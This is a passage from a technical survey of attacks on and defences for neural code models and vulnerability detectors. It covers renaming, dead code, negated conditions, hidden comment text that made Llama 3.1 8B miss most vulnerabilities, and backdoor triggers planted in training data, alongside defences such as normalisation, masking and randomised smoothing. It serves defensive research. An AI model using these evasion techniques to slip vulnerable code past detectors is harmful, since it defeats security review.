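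The evaluation log that Bielik and Vechev published with their code shows the same result in a form that is easier to compare with other studies. The GGNN with the full method classified 22,033 of 25,120 samples correctly, and 76% of those correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with about 60% for the ordinary GGNN and 67% after adversarial training alone. The full method's figure comes from a single run, while the other results are medians of three, but the gap is several times larger than the usual variation between runs.

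These gains from adversarial training look small beside those Yefet and colleagues achieved with code2vec, but the attacks are very different. Yefet and colleagues' attacker renames one variable in a single method, and their training uses a gradient to guide its search. Bielik and Vechev's attacker can combine any number of renamings, substitutions and structural edits across a file. Their finding that "adversarial training alone is insufficient" therefore comes from long inputs, a large perturbation set and a random search, and may not hold for a detector that reads one short function.

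The best evidence that refinement itself helps is an ablation in an earlier version of the paper. The GNT had to abstain unless it was certain, and the attack was weaker than in the published version. With abstention alone, the model answered 2.5% of the samples correctly, and 14.4% of those answers stayed correct under attack. Adversarial training raised the share that stayed correct to 28.9%, but the model then answered only 2.0% of the samples. With refinement and a sequence of models, it answered 24.1%, and 95.9% of those answers stayed correct. A training set about ten times as large raised the ordinary GNT's accuracy from 89.3% to 93.4% but left its robustness at about 54%.

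### What abstaining does to the robustness figure

If a wrong type is worse than no type, the model can keep abstaining. In this setting, the GNT abstained on about 70% of samples, and Bielik and Vechev report 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness. These figures are hard to compare with the others, because a model that always abstains has a robustness of 100%. Their detailed breakdown makes it possible to calculate the share of all samples on which the model was right and stayed right under every edit they tried:

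| Model | Abstains on | Robustness | Right under every edit tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, cautious | 70.6% | 99.98% | about 26% |
| GGNN, cautious | 69.3% | 99.01% | about 23% |
| GNT, full method, always answers | 0% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| GGNN, full method, always answers | 0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The cautious models therefore give fewer answers that hold up under attack, but they almost never give a wrong one. Edits misled the cautious GNT on only 0.01% of the samples it had originally abstained on, and the cautious GGNN on 1.46%.

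Some of the answered samples are probably trivial. In a training log for the LSTM, constants make up about 13% of the positions to predict, and the model gets 99.98% of them right after one pass over the data. If the test set has a similar mix, constants such as 1 and 16 could account for a large part of the 30% that the cautious models answer. Replacing 16 with 42 does not change the type, so these predictions are easy to make robust.

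Whether abstaining counts as success also depends on the task. In an editor, a missing type is a minor inconvenience for the programmer. In a vulnerability detector, an attacker who makes the model abstain evades detection if the pipeline lets unclassified code pass. If the pipeline sends such code to a human reviewer instead, a model that abstains on 70% of functions saves little work.

### Stronger searches and edits to the relevant part

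The published robustness figures come from 1,000 rounds of renaming and 300 rounds of structural edits per sample. In each round, the search draws an editing rate from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4, and edits each position with that probability. Taken literally, this makes the rate negative in around 40% of rounds, which would then change nothing. The search also does not use gradients to choose names, although Bielik and Vechev say that Yefet and colleagues' gradient attack would combine well with their own method.

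The earlier version of the paper shows how much the size of the search matters. With 230 edits per sample and a shorter list of edit types, the GNT with the full method had a robustness of 83.8%. Under the longer published attack, this fell to 62.3%, while the ordinary GNT fell only from 54.9% to 47.4%. Other details of the experiment may also have changed between the versions, but a further drop under a gradient-guided attack would not be surprising. However, Bielik and Vechev also restrict the search to positions that can still reach the prediction, so the same number of rounds covers a larger share of the relevant positions in a refined graph than in a full one. The 9-point gain of the GGNN with the full method over adversarial training therefore probably does not come from a weaker attack.

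A more serious objection is that an attacker can edit the part of the program the model still reads. Rath and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do this against Bielik and Vechev's defence. This is one reason their rules rewrite conditions, which are live code and often span several lines, making the edits more likely to overlap the vulnerable part of a function. They did not attack a model with refined graphs, so they have not tested this objection.

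The objection is weaker for the `parseInt` prediction than for `read_at`. JavaScript fixes the name `parseInt`, so an attacker can't simply rename the function. An attacker could write `const p = parseInt;` and then call `p(hex.substring(1), radix)`, but the experiments don't include this edit. In `read_at`, the attacker controls both relevant parts, the comparison and the array access. Changing `i > len` to `len < i` alters exactly the nodes that a good refinement would keep.

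The method also needs changes before it can protect a vulnerability detector. The flow calculation sends relevance to the node where the model makes its prediction. A detector that averages the final states of all nodes has no such node, and every node affects its prediction directly, however few edges remain. The designer would have to remove nodes as well, or add one node where the model makes its prediction and refine the paths that lead to it.

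### Checking every renaming

If the graph is small enough, the defender can check every possible renaming instead of searching for adversarial names. In the simplified example, the `parseInt` prediction depends on only one name that the attacker can change, `radix`. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, the defender can test every renaming in 10,000 runs of the model. If every run predicts "number", no renaming can change the answer. Without refinement, the attacker could rename `hex`, `radix`, `v` and `red` together in about $10^{16}$ ways.

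A complete check gives a proof for that program, without the sampling error of randomised smoothing and with a similar number of runs. It requires a finite set of possible inputs. A model with a fixed vocabulary meets this condition if it gives every unknown name the same vector, but a model that reads names character by character does not. The proof would not cover structural edits, and the number of runs would reach $10^8$ if two variables remained.

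Bielik and Vechev present exhaustive checking as an extension that is possible for some samples, but do not report how many they could verify. They also mention interval bound propagation, which passes a box containing every allowed word vector through the network and checks whether any point in the box could change the answer. They consider applying it to realistic networks an open problem.

### Slicing and pruning since 2023

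Later systems for vulnerability detection also reduce the program, mostly to improve accuracy. Some use program slicing, which selects code by program analysis. As *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes it, slicing starts from a criterion point, a line with an insecure variable or function call. Backward slicing collects everything that may influence that line, and forward slicing collects everything the line may affect. According to the paper, slices help because irrelevant code wastes tokens and leads models to rely on spurious features.

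In `read_at`, a backward slice from `buf[i]` includes the comparison and all three parameters, so almost the whole function remains. The slice leaves out any unused variable an attacker inserts, so the insertion doesn't change the model's input. The definition of a slice guarantees this, whereas adversarial training can only make the model less sensitive to the extra variable. An attacker can still change the input by renaming `i`, reordering the comparison, or adding `unsigned j = i;` and returning `buf[j]`, which makes the read depend on the copy.

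*Trace Gadgets* (2025) describes slices that contain a single execution path. For `read_at`, such a slice would contain only the path on which the test fails and the unsafe read happens. *Trace Gadgets* also points out that earlier slices still reflect the programmer's style. An attacker can exploit style by changing names or rewriting code in equivalent ways, so slicing would have to be combined with name masking or some other cleaning.

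Detectors that use GNNs can prune the graph itself. AMPLE, from *Vulnerability Detection with Graph Simplification and Enhanced Graph Representation Learning* (2023), removes about 42% of nodes and 17% of edges on average. *Keep It Simple* (2024) replaces AMPLE's fixed rules with a learned refinement called ANGLE. On the Reveal dataset, ANGLE reduces graphs to 26 nodes on average, compared with 91 for AMPLE.

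A graph of 26 nodes has fewer places for an attacker to edit, but it may not be more robust. AMPLE shortens the average distance between nodes by about 42%, so an edit to a surviving node reaches the rest of the graph in fewer steps. An edit might also cause a learned refinement to discard the vulnerable statement. Bielik and Vechev's rule is harder to manipulate by renaming because it depends only on types. The results for AMPLE and ANGLE concern graph size and detection accuracy, so their robustness remains an open question. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) tested attacks that alter the training graph, though not on program graphs, and found that removing edges reduced the damage but merging nodes weakened existing defences.

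### Learning the part that stays the same

In research on invariant learning, *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) treats each graph as an invariant subgraph, which determines the label, plus a spurious subgraph, whose relation to the label can change between environments. A model that learned to use only the invariant subgraph would be unaffected by edits to the rest of the graph.

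Finding the invariant part requires training data in which the spurious relation varies. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that if a spurious subgraph has the same relation to the label in every training environment, no learning algorithm can distinguish it from the invariant one. For example, if functions that use a certain logging call were as likely to be vulnerable in QEMU as in FFmpeg, a detector trained on those two projects could not learn that the call is irrelevant.

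For code, semantics-preserving edits offer a way around this problem. Renaming variables at random doesn't change a program's label, so it creates an environment in which names no longer predict the label. This works only for features that some available edit can alter, which is why adversarial training and refinement complement each other.

CausalVul is the clearest test of such ideas under hostile edits, although it uses transformers and leaves the input whole. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind it, showed that names strongly influence vulnerability detectors. CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable, but only 23% after its variables were renamed with names common in non-vulnerable functions. Random names barely affected the results on the Devign dataset.

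CausalVul tries to cancel the influence of such features. It trains a classifier on two inputs, the program's representation $R$ and a second representation $M$ that carries spurious features such as names, taken from another program. To classify a new program $x$, it averages over many values of $M$:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_{M} P(Y \mid x, M)\, P(M)$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means that the researcher sets the code to $x$, instead of observing code that some developer happened to write, so that habits which affect both the style and the number of bugs drop out. In practice, Rahman and colleagues average over 40 randomly chosen training programs. The table shows F1 scores on the Devign dataset for ordinary models and for the best CausalVul setting in each case:

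| Test set | GraphCodeBERT | With CausalVul | UniXcoder | With CausalVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Misleading names | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Misleading function calls in dead code | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The gains on unaltered code suggest that ignoring names need not reduce accuracy. The gains under attack are less certain. The best setting differs from case to case, and two of the three settings for function calls lowered GraphCodeBERT's F1 from 0.47 to 0.35 and 0.39. Rahman and colleagues also chose the altered test sets because they hurt the ordinary models most, and did not search again for edits that would fool CausalVul. An attacker who did so would probably find more edits that fool it.

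*Coca* (2024), a framework for GNN-based detectors, shows how these ideas might apply to program graphs. It trains the detector to give similar functions similar representations, then uses factual and counterfactual reasoning to find the statements that decide a verdict. These statements are meant to explain the verdict to developers, and the detector still reads the whole graph. *Coca* also points out that explanations which work by removing or keeping statements assume a robust detector. Pruning the graph with such explanations would have the same problem as using gradient scores. If the detector relies on a misleading name, the explanation will mark that name as important and the pruned graph will keep it.

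## The case for cleaning the program before the model reads it

Refinement and slicing leave parts of a program out of the model's input. A defender can also keep the whole program and rewrite it into a standard form, so that the attacker's edits disappear before the model runs. On images, this kind of preprocessing mostly failed once attackers adapted to it.

Preprocessing is more likely to work on programs than on images because a tool can undo some edits exactly. Whether the index in `read_at` is named `i` or `flag`, replacing the name with a fixed symbol gives the same text, the same graph and therefore the same prediction. JPEG compression doesn't guarantee this, since two images that differ by a few colour levels usually still differ after compression.

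### Masking variable names

Yefet and colleagues tested several such defences on code2vec. Masking replaces a variable name with an "unknown" symbol. The F1 scores again cover only methods that the undefended model gets right. The last two columns show robustness to attacks that aim for any wrong answer.

| Defence | Retraining | F1 without attack | Renaming | Unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
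| None | – | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Mask every name at test time | No | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Mask only an outlying name | No | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
| Train and test without names | Yes | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | Yes | 92.66 | 6.56% | 31.13% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | Yes | 98.00 | 3.18% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | Yes | 98.99 | 2.61% | 19.64% |

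Masking every name makes renaming useless to an attacker but lowers F1 by 20 points, because the model learned to rely on names and then receives none. Training without names recovers about half of that loss, since the model learns to use other clues. Masking also hides the name of an unused variable that an attacker adds, but the variable's declaration stays in the syntax tree, so the 100% figure against this attack probably means only that the attacker gains nothing by choosing the name.

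Masking variable names may reduce accuracy less for a graph network. With every variable masked, code2vec has no information about whether two of its syntax-tree paths end at the same variable. In a program graph, the LastRead and LastWrite edges still connect the uses of each variable. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Method names often resemble variable names, so masking removes useful information for predicting them, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that random names barely affected vulnerability detection on the Devign dataset.

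Limiting the vocabulary to frequent names gave no real protection when Yefet and colleagues tested it. They had hoped it would help because frequent names appear often enough in training for the model to learn stable vectors for them. Even with 10,000 names, robustness to renaming was only 6.56%, and with 50,000 or 100,000 it was lower than without the defence. An attacker needs only one name that fools the model, and 10,000 candidates are usually enough to find one.

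### Masking only the name that does not fit

Outlier detection keeps most names and masks at most one. It assumes that an adversarial name has little to do with the rest of the code, as `scsqbhj` has little to do with type conversion. For each variable $z$ in a snippet $c$, the filter measures how far the vector of $z$ lies from the others:

$$z^* = \underset{z\in Var(c)}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\left\|\frac{\sum_{v\in Sym(c),\,v\neq z} vec(v)}{|Sym(c)|} - vec(z)\right\|_2$$

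Here $Var(c)$ is the set of variables, $Sym(c)$ is the set of all identifiers and literals, and $vec$ maps a name to its vector. If the distance for $z^*$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the filter masks $z^*$ and changes nothing else.

Suppose `buf` is at (0.3, 0.3) and `len` at (0.1, 0.2), and ignore the other symbols in `read_at`. With the vectors from the DAMP example, renaming `i` to `flag` puts the third name at (0.9, −0.6). Its distance is 1.08, against 0.43 for `buf` and 0.42 for `len`, so a threshold of 1 masks `flag`. Renaming `i` to `tmp` gives a distance of about 0.67, which is below that threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would mask `tmp` as well, but a threshold of 0.25 would mask `buf` in the original, unattacked function.

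Yefet and colleagues saw the same trade-off on real methods. With a very low threshold, the model is almost as robust as one with every name masked, and almost as inaccurate. With a high threshold, it is as accurate and as vulnerable as the undefended model. They chose a threshold of $\sigma = 2.7$ on validation data, where it gave 75% robustness with a 2% loss of F1.

On the test set, the filter beat adversarial training on both F1 (97.92 against 94.98) and robustness to non-targeted renaming (74.35% against 68.8%), with no retraining. However, the comparison favours the filter, because Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew the filter's threshold could search only among names that pass it. The filter also helps little against some targeted attacks. Robustness to renaming meant to make the model predict `mergeFrom` rose from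 10.39% to 99.98%, but for `load` it rose only from 55.65% to 60.27%. Names that push the model towards `load` may fit in well with ordinary code.

### One form for all equivalent programs

Masking names is a guaranteed defence against renaming because it turns all renamed versions of a program into the same input. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to any list of transformations. The task is to identify which programmer wrote a piece of code, and the attacker may apply any number of transformations from the list.

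Imagine a graph in which every possible program is a node, and an edge runs from $x$ to $z$ if one listed transformation turns $x$ into $z$. This graph has nothing to do with the program graph that a GNN reads. Programs that a chain of edges connects, whatever the direction of the edges, form a component. A normaliser $\mathcal{N}$ picks one program in each component and maps every other member to it. If an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$, both lie in the same component, so $\mathcal{N}(x') = \mathcal{N}(x)$ and

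$$f(\mathcal{N}(x')) = f(\mathcal{N}(x))$$

for any classifier $f$. The proof needs no sampling and doesn't limit the number of edits. The defender trains $f$ on normalised programs and normalises each new program before classifying it.

An equivalent normaliser for images would be useless, because it would have to give the same output for any two pictures whose pixel values differ by at most 8. A chain of such small steps connects any picture to any other, so a cat and a dog would get the same output. This problem doesn't arise for programs, because two programs separated by any number of correct rewrites still do the same thing.

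Normalising lowers accuracy when one component contains programs with different correct answers. For example, if two programmers' code differs only in that one uses `for` loops and the other `while` loops, no classifier can tell them apart after normalisation. A vulnerability detector should not have this problem with edits that preserve all behaviour, because they do not turn vulnerable code into safe code. Wang and colleagues also prove that if every transformation is reversible, the best normalised classifier has the same robust accuracy as the best adversarially trained one. In theory, then, normalisation avoids the search for adversarial examples without lowering robust accuracy.

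Finding the exact normal form is too slow, because a component can grow exponentially with the number of transformations. Wang and colleagues therefore use FastNorm, which assigns each program a score, such as its number of `for` loops, and applies only rules that lower the score until none can lower it further. This process always stops, but it may reduce two equivalent programs to different forms, and the proof does not cover those cases.

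### Undoing a negated condition

NATGVD's negation rule shows how this works. Here is the body of `read_at` with an explicit `else`, still with its bug:

```c
if (i > len)
    return 0;
else
    return buf[i];
```

The attacker negates the condition and swaps the branches:

```c
if (i <= len)
    return buf[i];
else
    return 0;
```

A normaliser with two rules can undo this. One rule rewrites comparisons using only `<` and `!`, so `a > b` becomes `b < a`, `a <= b` becomes `!(b < a)`, and `a >= b` becomes `!(a < b)`. When the condition of an `if` with an `else` starts with `!`, the other rule deletes the `!` and swaps the branches.

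In the original, `i > len` becomes `len < i`. In the attacked version, `i <= len` becomes `!(len < i)`, and the swap then removes the `!`. Both end as

```c
if (len < i)
    return 0;
else
    return buf[i];
```

The parser builds identical graphs from these identical texts, so the GNN must give the same answer for each. After cleaning, the repaired function, with `i >= len`, becomes `if (i < len) return buf[i]; else return 0;`, so the model can still distinguish it from the buggy one.

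A program's score is 2 points for every `>`, `<=` or `>=` plus 1 point for every `!`. Each rule lowers the score by at least 1, and the score can't go below 0, so the process always stops. The attacked version starts at 2 and reaches 0 in two steps.

The two rules cannot undo the same attack on `read_at` as first written, because it has no `else`. Undoing it would need a third rule, which moves the code after a returning `if` into an `else` branch. The comparison rule also fails for floating-point numbers, because if `a` is "not a number", `a >= b` is false but `!(a < b)` is true.

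### What each normalisation removes and what it costs

A normaliser can work on names, unused code, loops and conditions, or it can first compile the program into an intermediate representation, a simplified code from which compilers generate machine instructions.

| Normalisation | Edits it removes | Edits it leaves | Signal it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables to a fixed scheme | Any renaming of local variables and parameters | New text in strings, fields and function names | Hints about purpose, such as `len` |
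| Remove dead code | Unused variables, branches that plainly never run | Code behind a condition the tool cannot resolve | An unused size or result that points to a bug |
| Give loops and conditions one form | Loop conversion, negation, reordering, splitting | Rewrites without a rule, or with an unmet side condition | Programming style, and types if the rules change them |
| Compile first | Comments, most local names, many differences in syntax | Instructions that the compiler does not simplify | Names, and code that the compiler deletes |

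*Style, Not Self* (2026) examines whether language models recognise their own code. To separate style from content, its normaliser removes comments and type annotations, renames local variables using a fixed scheme (`v_0`, `v_1` and so on), and reprints the program from its syntax tree. It has to keep top-level function names, imported names, built-in functions, attributes and strings. An attacker can therefore still insert a print statement with misleading text, an edit that worked well against code2seq.

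Normalisers are also easy to get wrong. The one in *Style, Not Self* at first missed the parameters of small inline functions, and a later version broke imports inside function bodies. If the scheme numbers variables in order of appearance, the defender must remove dead code before renaming, because an unused declaration at the top turns `v_0` into `v_1` everywhere.

Dead-code removal is exact only for code that is plainly dead, such as an unused variable or a branch under `if (0)`. *DCE-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to find unreachable code that compilers and programming editors miss, but its results are not certain because the model can be wrong. Neither approach helps against the NATGVD attack of Rath and colleagues, because the conditions it rewrites are live code.

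Rules that are safe for one task can be harmful for another. FastNorm replaces every integer type with `long long`, the widest standard one. That hardly matters for identifying an author, but it would hide an integer overflow from a vulnerability detector. In `read_at`, it would also make `i` signed, so a negative index could pass the test, giving the normalised function a bug that the original lacks.

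Compiling the program before the model reads it applies many of these rules at once, and compiler developers have tested them heavily. However, the code has to compile. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, used a benchmark of 5,000 C and C++ functions, of which only 1,434 were in the compilable subset. An optimising compiler may also delete an out-of-bounds read whose result the program never uses, which would remove the vulnerability from the model's input.

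Attackers have additional options with compiled code. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict whether two compiled functions are similar. One perturbation is a 100-byte sequence in which later instructions cancel earlier ones, for example by adding back a constant that was subtracted from a register. Another places misleading instructions after a jump that always skips them. An attacker who can submit only source code would probably need inline assembly to do the same, because an optimising compiler would simplify most such sequences.

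### Measured gains from normalising

Wang and colleagues evaluated their approach on 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, all solving the same eight competition problems. The attacker used a tree search over up to 42 transformations, of which FastNorm covers 35. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network:

| Training | Unaltered code | Attack with the 35 covered edits | Attack with all 42 edits |
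|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.1% |
| Normalised | 78.7% | 73.7% | 71.5% |

An exact normaliser, which the proof assumes, would give equal accuracy in the first two columns, so the five-point gap shows how far FastNorm is from exact. Normalising lowered accuracy on unaltered code by about ten points, but authorship is largely a matter of style, which the normaliser removes on purpose. The drop could be much smaller for type prediction or vulnerability detection. FastNorm leaves variable names alone because they reveal the author, and an attacker who knows this can concentrate on the seven edits it does not cover.

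These results may understate how well adversarial training can work. Each adversarial program took minutes to find, so Wang and colleagues weakened the search, fine-tuned an existing model, and generated new examples only once per pass over the data. The model reached about 60% against the weakened attack but 25.1% against the full one. Even with these shortcuts, training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by normalising the edits that have exact rules and training adversarially on the rest.

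The same pattern appears in large language models used to detect vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues hid optimised text in comments, macros and disabled preprocessor blocks. The text in disabled blocks made Llama 3.1 8B miss 99% of the vulnerabilities it had caught before. Stripping comments and preprocessor lines reduced the success of all three attacks to zero, but had no effect on attacks through variable names and dead branches.

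Stripping comments also changed Llama's answers on unattacked code, raising the number of vulnerable functions it flagged from 1,552 to 1,685 of 5,000. The change is a concern even though detections rose, because it shows that comments, which appear in 57% of the functions, had influenced the verdicts. A defender should therefore train or at least recalibrate the detector on normalised code, as Wang and colleagues do.

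Some defenders rewrite the program with a language model instead of fixed rules. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tests this against backdoors, where an attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later uses it to control the model. Ten language models almost entirely neutralised triggers made of inserted code. When the triggers were made by rewriting code without changing its behaviour, the best of the ten disrupted only 48.17% of them, and larger models were not consistently better. Attackers fixed these triggers in advance, so an attacker who could revise the code after each attempt might do better.

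A more basic gap in all these methods is that no list covers every real rewrite. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) compares neighbouring versions of the same repository that have the same functionality and vulnerability. AI agents' success rate at analysing the vulnerability still varied significantly between versions. These agents are not graph networks, but a graph network would also receive different inputs from such versions, and a normaliser that handles loops and negations would not make those inputs identical.

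### Detecting and repairing suspect programs

Normalising every program can remove useful signal from the many that nobody has attacked. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, change only the programs that the model has probably misclassified. To find them, their tool, CodeDenoise, makes several copies of each program and gives one random variable a new random name in each copy. If the model's majority prediction on the copies differs from its prediction on the original, CodeDenoise ranks the names in the program by how much attention the model gives them. A second model then proposes a replacement for each name in turn until the prediction changes.

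CodeDenoise describes a model that mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort because of a variable named `a1_selection`. Renaming the variable to `count` corrected the answer, but none of 20 randomly chosen names did. Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of wrong answers and raised accuracy by 2.04 percentage points, taking 0.48 seconds per program. In the comparison with fine-tuning, it turned 0.07% of correct answers into wrong ones. Without its suspicion test, that share rose from 0.28% to 13.32% on defect prediction.

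These were mostly ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, and the suspicion test may miss a good attack. By default, Tian and colleagues make as many copies of the program as it has variables and rename one variable in each. If a single adversarial name causes the error, only about one copy replaces it. The others keep the bad name and will probably repeat the wrong answer, so the majority answer stays wrong unless renaming other variables also changes it. EP-Shield, a 2025 method that Sun and colleagues recommend as a next step, instead uses a language model to judge and repair suspicious names.

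A defender can also reject a strange program without repairing it. Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, calculate an energy from the scores $f_i(x)$ that a classifier gives each class $i$:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

A program's energy is low when the model gives any class a high score. Bui and Yu train the model to give low energy to programs from its own dataset and high energy to programs from another collection, then reject any program whose energy is above a threshold. For one tree-based network, a threshold that caught 95% of the programs from the other collection also wrongly rejected 68.62% of those from the model's own dataset before this training, and none after it.

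Detecting foreign programs is easier than detecting attacks. The foreign test programs came from the same collection as the foreign training programs, while an attacked program is a lightly edited version of a familiar one. An attack that raises the score of the wrong class also lowers the program's energy, so the program passes the detector more easily. Bui and Yu found that training with foreign programs made models more stable. Renaming a variable at random changed 10.49% of one model's predictions, down from 16.39%, but Bui and Yu did not search for names that would fool the model.

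Rejecting inputs can also make the model much less useful. When Bui and Yu applied an energy threshold to ordinary test methods from projects outside the training set, it rejected 64% of them. F1 on the rest was 74.38, compared with 44.34 when they discarded 64% at random, so the energy does identify methods that the model handles badly. But a vulnerability detector that rejected two thirds of new functions would leave most of the work to human reviewers.

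## The case for voting over randomly renamed copies

A normaliser gives every renamed version of a program the same text, so the attacker's names never reach the model. Voting instead runs the model on many copies of the program, each with its names randomly changed, and takes the majority answer. The effect of an adversarial name tends to depend on its exact spelling, so the attack should fail on most of the copies.

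Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, turned this idea into a defence called ENBECOME. It is a form of randomised smoothing, so it is also meant to report how many variables can be renamed without changing the model's answer. It needs no training and uses only the model's answers.

### Random changes that leave the program intact

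Image smoothing adds Gaussian noise to its input, but such noise can't be added to a variable name. A defender could add it to the name's vector instead, but, as with SPACE, a real rename may move the vector farther than the method covers.

Smoothing for ordinary text changes random words, which in code would include keywords and brackets. In an example from Han and colleagues, the opening of a C function changes from `static void func` to `CratWc voMq fDnc`. A text model can still process this, but a parser cannot build a graph from it. Randomly changing `>` to `>=` in `read_at` would leave code that compiles but no longer has the bug.

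ENBECOME therefore changes only names that the programmer chose. For each copy, it picks about 90% of them at random, then inserts, replaces or deletes characters, with more edits for longer names. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way, so the links between the uses of each variable stay the same. One copy of `read_at` might contain `buQf`, `ln` and an unchanged `i`. On a program graph, the copies would differ only in their node labels, so the parser would need to run only once.

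Han and colleagues treat any character edit inside a name as safe, which is not quite right. Adding an `f` to the name `i` gives the keyword `if`, and an edit can also produce a name the program already uses. A real implementation would need to check for both.

The idea of smoothing a code model by renaming is older than ENBECOME. Tian and colleagues based CodeDenoise's test for suspicious predictions on randomised smoothing and measured the size of a change by the number of renamed identifiers, but they did not derive a guarantee.

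### From votes to a radius

The guarantee is measured in the number of names changed, so renaming `i` counts as one change, however often `i` occurs and however strange the new name is. The derivation adapts one from Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), which smooths an image classifier by keeping a few random pixels in each copy of the image and blanking the rest.

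Suppose a program has $h$ names, each copy keeps $k$ of them at random and hides the others, and the attacker renames $r$ of the $h$. If none of the attacker's names is among the $k$ that a copy keeps, that copy is the same whether the defender started from the original program or the attacked one, so the model's answer is the same too. The share of copies that keep at least one altered name is

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

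and only these copies can change their votes. Let $g$ be the share of all possible copies that vote for the winning answer. Han and colleagues argue that the attacker can lower $g$ by at most $\beta\,\overline{g}$, so the answer survives if

$$\underline{g} - \beta\,\overline{g} > 0.5$$

Here $\underline{g}$ and $\overline{g}$ are lower and upper confidence bounds on $g$. The defender calculates both bounds from the votes, each with an error probability of 0.1%. The certified radius is the largest $r$ that meets the condition.

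If a function has 10 names and each copy keeps one, then $\beta = r/10$. If 90 of 100 copies of this function vote "vulnerable", the bounds are about 0.775 and 0.964.

| Renamed variables | $\beta$ | $\underline{g} - \beta\,\overline{g}$ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.679 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.582 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.486 | No |

The radius is 2. With 80 votes it would be 1, and with all 100 it would be 4.

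Two inconsistencies in the paper make its radii harder to interpret. Han and colleagues first use $k$ for the number of names that ENBECOME edits, but their proof needs it to be the number it keeps. If $k$ were the number edited, 9 in the example, $\beta$ would be 0.9 for a single rename and even a unanimous vote would certify nothing. They also define the radius as a number of renames that is still safe, but describe their algorithm as guaranteeing the answer for fewer than $r$ renames. If the algorithm returns the first unsafe number, each true guarantee is one rename smaller than reported.

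The algorithm also certifies only the test programs that the vote classifies correctly, which is possible because their correct labels are known. A deployed detector doesn't have these labels, so it could certify that its answer would not change even when that answer is wrong.

### The proof assumes masks, and ENBECOME edits characters

The derivation assumes that hiding a name removes all information about it, but ENBECOME edits names randomly instead of hiding them. If the attacker renames `len` to `scsqbhj`, random edits might turn the first into `lenQ` or `ln` and the second into `scsqhj`. The two sets of copies barely overlap, so the step in the proof that treats them as identical fails. Heavier editing makes the sets overlap more, but not completely, since a long name still tends to produce a long scrambled one. The certified radii therefore don't hold for the procedure that Han and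 colleagues ran. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work which smoothed a language model with random character edits gave no certificates for individual inputs.

The factor $\overline{g}$ is a smaller problem. It assumes that copies that keep an altered name vote like the average copy. Suppose 90% of all copies vote "vulnerable", including every copy that keeps `i`. Renaming `i` could then lower that share by 10 points, but the formula allows for only 9. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, use a similar factor, which they estimate by sampling and then approximate by the vote share. Levine and Feizi leave it out and subtract all of $\beta$, which is always valid. In the worked example, their bound gives 0.475 for three renames and 0.575 for two, so the radius stays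 at 2.

Replacing the character edits with a fixed mask symbol would fix the main step. Zeng and colleagues do this for text and could certify over half of the news articles in one dataset against any change to five words. But they also train the model on masked text, whereas ENBECOME's main selling point is that it needs no training. Code2vec lost 20 points of F1 when Yefet and colleagues masked the names in its input without retraining it.

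Masking also weakens the case for voting. If each copy hides 90% of the names, the model sees almost as little as it would with every name masked. Masking every name resists any number of renames and needs only one run of the model, so voting is worth the extra runs only if the few names left in each copy add enough accuracy. Han and colleagues don't compare voting with masking every name. In their shortest programs, which have six names, the two may be the same. A tenth of six is less than one, and if ENBECOME rounds this down to zero, every name is masked, $\beta$ is 0 and the formula certifies every possible renaming.

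### Measured results

The attack experiments don't depend on the proof. Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME on CodeBERT with SPACE and with RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles. The attacks were MHM and ALERT, which rename variables, and CODA, which they describe as targeting structure. The table shows the percentage of attacked programs that each model got wrong. Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

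| Task and attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 |
| Defect detection, ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 |
| Defect detection, CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 |
| Defect detection, average | 42.43 | 21.77 | 27.29 | 9.74 |
| Clone detection, average | 21.51 | 5.54 | 12.47 | 1.33 |

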